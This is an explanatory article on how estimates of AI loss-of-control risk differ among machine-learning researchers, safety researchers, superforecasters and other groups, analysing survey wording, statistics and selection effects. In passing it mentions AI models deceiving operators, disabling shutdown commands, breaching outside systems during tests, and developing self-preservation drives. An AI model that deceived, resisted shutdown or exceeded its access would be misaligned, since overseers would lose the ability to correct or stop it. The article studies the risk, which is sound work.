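# How forecasts of AI loss of control differ by the forecaster's field

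## What a loss-of-control forecast measures

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) traces the worry to 1965, when the mathematician Irving J. Good predicted a machine that would surpass people at every intellectual task and design better machines. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

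Surveys and forecasting tournaments have since asked thousands of people how likely a disaster of this kind is, and the answers vary with the respondent's field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 exercise that recruited people because they disagreed. The median worried participant, an expert in the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.

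The question became a public one in 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July and August several cases came to light in which advanced AI models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and that a congressional subcommittee asked for a briefing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that in September a researcher's resignation post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" drew over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI developer Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

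The estimates that circulated that month referred to different outcomes. Hubinger's was for extinction within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes less severe than extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety research at OpenAI, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

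### Who makes the forecasts

Machine-learning researchers know from building and training AI systems what current methods can do and how often a trained model does something its makers did not intend. But in a survey of 2,778 researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues, only about 10% had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

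AI safety researchers work on reducing severe risks from AI. They run the experiments in which models deceive their operators or disable a shutdown command, so they see misbehaviour in the laboratory most closely. Many of them presumably chose the work because they already thought the risk was serious, which makes it hard to treat their average forecast as an independent judgment.

Superforecasters have practice in turning vague evidence into probabilities and have seen those probabilities scored. Most of the questions that earned them the title were about geopolitics and were settled within about a year.

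National security professionals know how adversaries exploit a technology and how large organisations respond to warnings; 111 of them answered the survey by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues. Policymakers know what a government can do and how long it takes, but they often know little about AI itself. Participants in the working group behind *AI Loss of Control Risk* thought that laboratories focused on specifics while policymakers lacked general awareness of what loss of control is, and two crisis simulations supported this view.

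The groups overlap. A safety researcher who publishes at a machine-learning conference can be included in a survey of machine-learning researchers, and a former official may now work on AI policy.

### Four events under one name

Surveys cover at least four different events: AI operating outside human control, permanent human disempowerment, a catastrophe above a stated death toll, and human extinction. Headline writers tend to conflate them.

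Even the plainest-sounding outcome, AI operating outside human control, has no settled definition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, by an international panel of experts, refers to systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Both wordings appear in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). If a laboratory could not shut down a model for one afternoon, that would arguably meet the European definition but would not meet the Report's. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these and other definitions and found no consensus. One of the main differences was whether control could be recovered.

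Some definitions are far looser. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 includes a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". By that definition, loss of control has already happened many times, and a forecaster should put its probability close to 100%. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) similarly notes that a chatbot getting round one of its own safeguards technically qualifies. To address this, Stix and colleagues sort events into three degrees. A deviation does some harm and is easy to contain, a bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and a strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. A respondent asked about "loss of control" may have in mind anything from a misbehaving chatbot to human extinction.

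It is also ambiguous whether loss of control includes control that people give up willingly. People might hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or because competitors have done so, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists as passive loss of control. This would have no obvious date, which makes forecasts of it harder to judge.

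Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses for good the ability to decide its own future, whether or not anyone dies. Survey questions seldom cover it alone. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a researcher who expects AI systems to rule over a living, comfortable humanity can give the same answer as one who expects everybody to die. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. Permanent AI rule over billions of prosperous people would not count, so someone who thought it likely would give a high probability for Grace's question and a low one for the Institute's.

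The forecast probability of a catastrophe depends heavily on the threshold used to define it. The national security survey set the threshold at more than 10 million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* required more than a tenth of humanity (roughly 800 million people today) to die within five years. A panel of 272 experts convened by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The Institute also asked about a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave that a 62% chance by 2050. The median expert gave the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date a 1% chance if AI progress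 was slow and a 5% chance if it was rapid.

Extinction is the narrowest event. Ezra Karger, who led a large forecasting tournament on existential risk in 2022, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the tournament asked about extinction separately from catastrophe. The tournament counted a surviving population below 5,000 as extinction.

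The four events only partly form a sequence in which each leads to the next. Extinction entails disempowerment, so nobody can consistently rate extinction as more likely than disempowerment. But AI systems could escape control without killing anyone, and a terrorist could use an obedient AI system to help kill millions.

### One person, several numbers

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 33% chance that AI will escape human control, and a 10% chance that mass death will follow if it does. The chance of mass death by that route is 3.3% (0.33 × 0.10). If the forecaster also thinks that one in ten such disasters would go on to kill everyone, the chance of extinction by that route is 0.33%. The same person can therefore give figures of 33%, 3.3% and 0.33% for loss of control, mass death and extinction without contradiction.

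AI could also cause mass death without a loss of control, and a question about an "AI-caused catastrophe" usually includes those cases. If the forecaster puts the chance of a deadly misuse of AI at 0.02 in worlds where control holds, the total becomes 0.033 + 0.67 × 0.02, or about 0.046.

Another forecaster might put the chance of lost control at only 0.05 and the chance of mass death after it at 0.66, which also gives 0.033. The two forecasters agree about deaths, but their estimates for loss of control differ more than sixfold. They would probably want different policies, since only one of them thinks a loss of control is usually survivable. A survey that covered only deaths would miss this disagreement.

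The period a forecast covers matters as much as its wording. A steady risk of 1% a year compounds to a little under 10% over a decade and to about 52% between 2026 and 2100. In the 2023 exercise, the sceptics gave 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100, but 30% for a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The worried group gave 40% for the broader set. The ratio between the two groups' forecasts was more than 160 to 1 on the first question and 4 to 3 on the second. Because the organisers lengthened the period and widened the list of harms together, it is unclear from these figures how much each change contributed.

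### Conditional forecasts

An unconditional forecast gives the probability of an event, all things considered, while a conditional forecast gives its probability assuming that something else happens. The two look identical when a newspaper leaves out the assumption. Christiano, for instance, wrote that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better safety methods. This claim doesn't include the probability that they would build it that way. Grace and colleagues likewise asked respondents how good or bad the effects of human-level AI would be, assuming that it would exist at some point.

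In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Suppose two forecasters accept both figures and, for simplicity, think no other pace is possible. If one considers rapid progress 10% likely, their unconditional forecast is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. If the other considers it 90% likely, theirs is 9.2%. Their survey answers about the danger of AI would differ about threefold, even though they disagree only about how fast it will progress.

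### Median and mean

Surveys summarize many answers with one figure, usually the median (the middle answer when all are in order) or the mean (the sum divided by the number of answers). If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 62%, the mean would fall to 7.6% and the median would stay at 5%.

In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some researchers gave much higher estimates. Journalists who report a 5% risk and those who report 16% may therefore be using the same results.

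Another 661 researchers, chosen at random, estimated the probability of the same outcome through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median was 10% and their mean 19.4%. These estimates should not be higher than those for the outcome from any AI-related cause, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could bring it about. No one saw both questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Mentioning a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to picture. Wording can change estimates by far more than a factor of two. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was put. Estimates fell sharply when people first saw example odds for rare events.

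### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast whose outcome is known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. Suppose one person gives a 33% probability to a loss of control within ten years and another gives 1%. If ten years pass without one, they score 0.33² = 0.109 and 0.01² = 0.0001. If control is lost, they score 0.67² = 0.449 and 0.99² = 0.980.

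One outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy, since an event with a true probability of 33% fails to happen about two times in three. Over many questions, though, forecasters score best by reporting the probabilities they believe. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

However, squaring the errors means that even a large relative error about a rare event barely changes the score. If the true chance of a disaster is 2%, a forecaster who says 0.12% scores on average only 0.00035 worse than one who says 2%, though the difference between those probabilities matters enormously to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. The problem is still theoretical for loss of control, because no forecast of it has come due and every score cited in this debate comes from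 some other question.

### The inside view and the outside view

Forecasters also differ in how they arrive at a number. Those who take the inside view reason from details of the case, such as how a company trains its models, what goals a model might acquire, and which safeguards could fail. Those who take the outside view start from how often similar events have happened and adjust from there.

The outside view has a good record on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, and individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

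When an event has no precedent, it is hard to decide which past events are similar. In the 2023 exercise, the sceptics and the worried group both took outside views, but these supported opposite conclusions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

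The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, a clear example of the inside view. Such arguments weaken quickly as steps are added. If each of five steps is 80% likely given the ones before, the probability that all five hold is only 0.33. The usual reply is that several arguments may support the same conclusion, so it can be true even if one of them fails. The sceptics were mostly unpersuaded by these theoretical arguments, but said they would change their forecasts if AI systems demonstrated dangerous capabilities in the real world.

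## Technical expertise: researchers who build AI and researchers who study its risks

AI experts fall into at least two groups whose typical estimates of the risk differ about fivefold, though journalists often report them as one group with one view. In the 2023 survey of published machine-learning researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and none gave less than 5%.

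The gap predates the current AI boom. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day match a typical human at most professions, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to existential catastrophe. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work) gave existential catastrophe 24% on average, while the 29 who replied from the 100 most-cited authors in AI gave it 8%. People who attend AGI conferences presumably already think that AGI is possible and important, so the difference may come from who attended rather than what they learned there. The same doubt applies to every later comparison between people who build AI and people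 who study its dangers.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The 2023 figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the team collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at five leading conferences and one journal. They found working e-mail addresses for 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 (15%) replied. The team offered everyone $50 to respond, because a pilot had shown that this raised the response rate substantially. The invitation gave the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people already worried about AI would have no special reason to reply.

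Almost all respondents estimated how good or bad human-level AI would be for humanity in the long run, on a five-point scale like Müller and Bostrom's. Each respondent also gave a probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, answering one of three randomly assigned wordings of the question.

| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
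| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human-level AI, assuming it exists, proves "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Respondents were randomly assigned one of the three extinction wordings, so the three groups should hold much the same views. Any difference between their answers, beyond ordinary sampling noise, must come from the wording. The means for the loss-of-control and general wordings differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 round had far fewer respondents but showed the same pattern, with medians of 10% and 5% and means of 20.5% and 15.7%.

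The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, though. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% while answers shift, then jump to 10%. Here it jumped because the share of respondents giving at least 10% rose from 47% to 51%, passing one half. That is a difference of about four respondents in every hundred, so the 10% median is weak evidence that machine-learning researchers especially fear losing control.

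Adding a 100-year deadline changed the answers less. The mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. If the drop is real, the researchers expect nearly 90% of the risk to fall within the next century.

The answers have also been fairly stable over time. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though researchers moved their forecast for human-level AI 13 years earlier. These changes are compatible because the question has no deadline and an earlier arrival need not make the outcome worse.

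Other surveys of similar groups have produced different figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 conference authors, who gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. They also cite a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, 36% of whom thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The 36% is a share of respondents, not a probability, and a linguist who considers such a catastrophe 1% likely could reasonably call it plausible.

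The 2023 figures are still in use, although Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods described the 2024 results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) put the general extinction wording to 241 language models and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers surveyed in 2023. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. However, the 2023 question concerned all AI progress and did not offer stopping as an option,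 so the difference between the two shares does not reliably show how much opinion has changed.

### Who stayed away, and what the questions assume

The survey's response rate was 15%, so answers from the people who did not reply could have changed the results considerably. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which summarizes the results, commented that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, may never have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently.

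A rough calculation shows how large that bias would have to be. On the question about long-run impact, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome and 42% gave less. If researchers who would give less than 5% were only 73% as likely to reply as the others, the whole population would divide evenly, and any wider gap in response rates would put the true median below 5%. Gaps this wide do occur, since women replied at about 66% of the average rate, according to AI Impacts. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, which probably biases the results downward, because respondents from Asia gave a higher median risk (10%) than those from Europe or North America (5%).

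Grace replies that sceptics could hardly have avoided the survey because of its questions about risk, since they did not know those questions were coming. The invitation did not mention risk, extinction first came up on the third page, and about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. Her team also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5% figure, but weaker evidence about committed sceptics, who may have thought about the subject at length and concluded that surveys about it are not worth answering.

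Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that human-level AI will one day exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

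Only one of the four questions in the table contains the assumption, and that question produced the lowest mean, so the assumption does not seem to have inflated the results. On the three extinction wordings, a researcher who thinks human-level AI is impossible could enter zero. Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to answer because all four questions mention human extinction. Comparing them cannot show how much the mention itself raises people's estimates. Measuring that would require a question that doesn't mention extinction.

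Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey because its questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the survey's list of venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they get less email. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers, which addresses that concern but not the omission of the ethics conferences. Critics also noted that AI Impacts has received money from funders in the effective altruism movement, many of whom take extinction risk from AI seriously. Grace responded that much of the money raised for the survey goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias.

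Grace's main reply to the critics was that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that someone should run at least one survey to find out. She has also said that people used to assume nobody working in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses are enough to refute this. Her argument is a sound defence of the survey as a record of opinion, but Grace herself describes the numbers as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

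The estimates may also be too high because people who seldom deal with small probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. AI Impacts responds that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave figures well above 5%, which are hard to explain as misplaced decimals. This response is reasonable, but it does not fully account for the experiment on college graduates, whose estimates fell sharply after they saw the odds of rare events such as death by lightning. Repeating that experiment on machine-learning researchers would show whether their technical training protects them from this error.

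### What researchers worry about most

A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?", which avoided suggesting extinction as an answer. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of them, other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and the effect on jobs in 7.1%. Existential risk came up in 3.4%, making it the sixteenth most common concern.

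Half of Grace's respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 5% or more. This is compatible with the other survey's result, because its open question recorded only each researcher's greatest worry, not how likely they thought each outcome was. Suppose 100 researchers all believe that AI has a 5% chance of eventually ending humanity and a 95% chance of filling the next election campaign with fake videos. If asked for their greatest worry, all 100 may well name the fake videos, in which case none would name extinction. Grace's respondents also rated 11 possible AI problems, and 86% thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem.

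The 3.4% for "existential risk" also depends on how Karanam defined the categories. Worries about alignment and control (whether AI systems do what people intend and stay under their direction) were a separate category with 4.0%, and disempowerment was another with 1.0%, so an answer about losing control of AI could fall outside "existential risk". Together the three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers, and perhaps less, because some answers fell into more than one category. AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4%, against 15% for its own, which makes the London survey more vulnerable to bias from differences between people who responded and people who didn't.

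The London result does, however, count against using the 5% figure to infer what worries researchers most. If they weighed their worries by probability times the number of people harmed, a 5% chance of everybody dying would outweigh almost anything else on the list. Most of them do not seem to think this way. Perhaps they consider extinction too distant to worry about, or perhaps they gave the 5% figure only because they were asked for a number. Asking the same people both questions, in random order, would help distinguish these explanations.

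### People who work on AI safety

The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security collected attendees' answers before the meeting and published those of the 59 people who consented. The mean was 34%, half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the range was 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more. The spread among safety specialists is therefore wider than the gap between the median safety specialist and the median machine-learning author.

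Unlike Grace's, the Summit's question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would count. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from effects of that kind, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Grace's closest wording has a 100-year deadline, and the answers to it had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The Summit's median is five times as high, but its mean is only about 2.4 times as high, because a minority of machine-learning researchers are as worried as the people at the Summit. The Summit answers are also more than two years newer, and AI advanced a great deal in between.

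Some of the gap comes from how people interpret the word "disempowerment". One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Machine-learning researchers, most of whom have spent little time on such questions, may take the word to mean something closer to extinction.

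The larger difficulty is that researchers choose whether to enter AI safety, and those who already think the risk is high may be more likely to do so. Suppose 1,000 researchers start out with no special knowledge of AI risk, and that 600 of them put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, 300 at 10% and 100 at 50%. Suppose also that 1% of the first group go into safety work, along with 3% of the second and 20% of the third. The safety field then has 35 members, 20 of whom put the risk at 50%. Its median estimate is 50% and its mean is 32%, compared with 5% and 11% among the original thousand, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Selection of this strength could produce a gap as wide as the one between the two surveys.

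The Summit's organisers further filtered the participants by choosing whom to invite. A critic complained that they had favoured people from one intellectual circle, and an organiser accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers evidence that selection can produce high estimates without any expertise. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, using a question adapted from Grace's. Before the event began, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, far above the Summit's 25%. The paper names the audience's choice to attend as a likely reason for the difference, along with changes to the wording, the use of bands instead of free answers, and two years of AI progress between the surveys. If members of the public who are interested in the subject tend to answer around 50%, special insight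 isn't needed to explain a median of 25% among people who have made it their career.

Safety researchers may still be right. People may choose a field because they have judged its importance correctly, as many epidemiologists presumably did before 2020. Machine-learning researchers also chose their field, and someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% might well have decided not to build AI. This self-selection may make their 5% too low, just as it may make the safety researchers' 25% too high.

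### Does knowledge raise concern?

Safety researchers' estimates deserve extra weight if they worry more because they know more, but an outsider can largely ignore their extra worry if selection explains all of it. The first piece of evidence is a correlation in Grace's survey, where respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

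The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a larger difference that is probably a mistake. In it, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. But only 38% of all respondents gave at least 10%, so the three figures fit together only if about 3% of the roughly 970 people who had thought a moderate amount gave an answer that high. The preprint also lists the same median, 5%, for people who had thought more and people who had thought less. The difference between 9% and 5% is safer to use, and it is small. Machine-learning researchers who have thought a lot about the subject are still much closer to their colleagues than to the people at the Summit.

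Severin Field examined knowledge more directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field e-mailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at one leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew several ideas from the safety literature and rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
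|---|---|---|---|
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far off to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups nearly agree that advanced AI systems will come to protect themselves. They disagree most about whether catastrophic risks are overstated and whether an off switch will always work. On this evidence, they disagree more about whether people could stop AI than about what it will want. The safety researchers' averages are fragile, however, because they almost certainly come from only seven people. Every average is a whole number of sevenths (1.29 is 9 ÷ 7, for example). Most of the safety researchers in the sample also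 came from a single fellowship programme.

Field found that experts who hold one belief about AI as a "tool" tend to hold the others, and concluded that experts fall into two clusters. Some see AI as a controllable tool, which they expect to have no goals of its own and to obey the off switch. Others see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. But these correlations don't show that there are two separate groups, because they would also appear if experts were spread along a single line from relaxed to worried, with most of them near the middle. The average answers to most of the statements do lie near the middle of the scale.

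Respondents' knowledge of safety ideas was uneven. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew the idea well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

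Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement. Researchers differ widely on whether people could simply switch off a dangerous AI system, and the safety literature explains why a system might resist, which gives readers a reason to stop relying on the switch. But worried people also have a reason to read that literature, and this would produce the same correlation. "Instrumental convergence" is also one community's term, so knowing it may indicate whom a researcher spends time with. Safety researchers could even be producing much of the correlation by themselves, since they know the terms and worry a lot. Recalculating it among academics alone would be a simple check.

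Field also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence because it randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth, the control, was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern, because just 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, and a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for years of study.

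A proper test would need a random sample of machine-learning researchers, paid enough that those unconcerned about the risk also took part. Some, chosen at random, would spend several weeks studying the best safety research, while the others spent as long on an unrelated subject. Everyone would estimate the risk before the course, just after it and a year later. If knowledge explains the gap between researchers who have thought a lot and those who have thought little, the safety group's estimates should rise by around four percentage points more than the other group's. Answers to this kind of question vary widely (the standard deviation in Grace's survey was 23 points), so detecting a four-point difference in the final averages would take about 520 people in each group. Adjusting for the estimates made before the course would reduce that number, but the study would still need far more people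 than Field's experiment had.

Even then, a rise in estimates would show only that the material is persuasive, and a good argument for a false conclusion can be persuasive too. A third group could study the best sceptical work for the same length of time. If each course moved people towards its authors' views, the experiment would have measured persuasion. If the safety course raised estimates and the sceptical course barely lowered them, it would be much harder to attribute the safety researchers' concern to selection alone.

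## Forecasting skill: superforecasters against subject experts

Superforecasters are selected for accuracy alone, regardless of their opinions about AI, so they seem to offer an independent check on researchers, who chose their own fields. In 2022, after superforecasters and AI experts were paid to debate each other for months, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert 3%.

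### What the title shows

The title "superforecaster" comes from forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran with US government funding. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as an election result abroad, a move in the price of gold or an outbreak of protests. The organisers scored the estimates once the outcomes were known, and about the top 2% of each year's entrants became superforecasters. Karger, who led the 2022 tournament, told 80,000 Hours that superforecasters as a group stayed accurate on later questions. That is stronger evidence of skill than one year's high score, because some people reach the top of any large contest by luck.

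Almost all of this evidence concerns the near future. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note that the average question in one large comparison stayed open for 214 days. They also cite a study in which experts were much less accurate over 25 years than over two, but still beat simple extrapolation from past rates on some kinds of question. Nobody has measured how accurate forecasts are over 75 years.

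Some of superforecasters' skill probably carries over to questions about AI. They have practice in weighing conflicting opinions and stating low probabilities precisely. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests that they may also be less prone to groupthink than specialists. Whether AI systems could overpower humanity also depends partly on how governments, armies and ordinary people respond, and most AI researchers have no special knowledge of that.

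The reasons for doubt are at least as strong. Superforecasters learned from quick feedback, which a question about 2100 cannot provide. They also learned mostly on events that could easily have gone either way. According to Karger, most of the evidence about forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, and there is very little research on whether people can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk. Testing forecasts of small risks takes many outcomes, which nobody can collect for human extinction. For example, if a forecaster gave 3% to each of 100 unrelated events and 3% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened. So even if none did, 100 questions would be just about enough to show that the forecaster was too pessimistic.

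Karger's case for trusting the experts is that AI may be changing so fast that only people working at its frontier can follow it. Superforecasters built their track record in more ordinary times, on questions where the past was a fair guide to the future.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or long-run risk in general. Research assistants chose the experts from about 500 applicants. Karger calls them a convenience sample, meaning they were people willing to take part rather than a random draw from their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so these experts have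 the same selection problem as AI safety researchers.

The superforecasters also chose whether to take part. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If others stayed away for the same reason, superforecasters in general may be even less worried than those in the tournament.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

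Superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The tournament's organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for participants whose short-run forecasts scored well. They also gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

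They were much further apart on AI's long-run dangers, as the medians that Hadshar reports show.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
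| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median for extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio fell to about 37 for extinction by 2050 and about 8 by 2100, so a good part of the disagreement is about how soon AI could become dangerous. The groups were closer on how bad a catastrophe would be if one happened. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe is crude, but it suggests that superforecasters expected about 18% of AI catastrophes this century to end in extinction, and AI experts about 25%.

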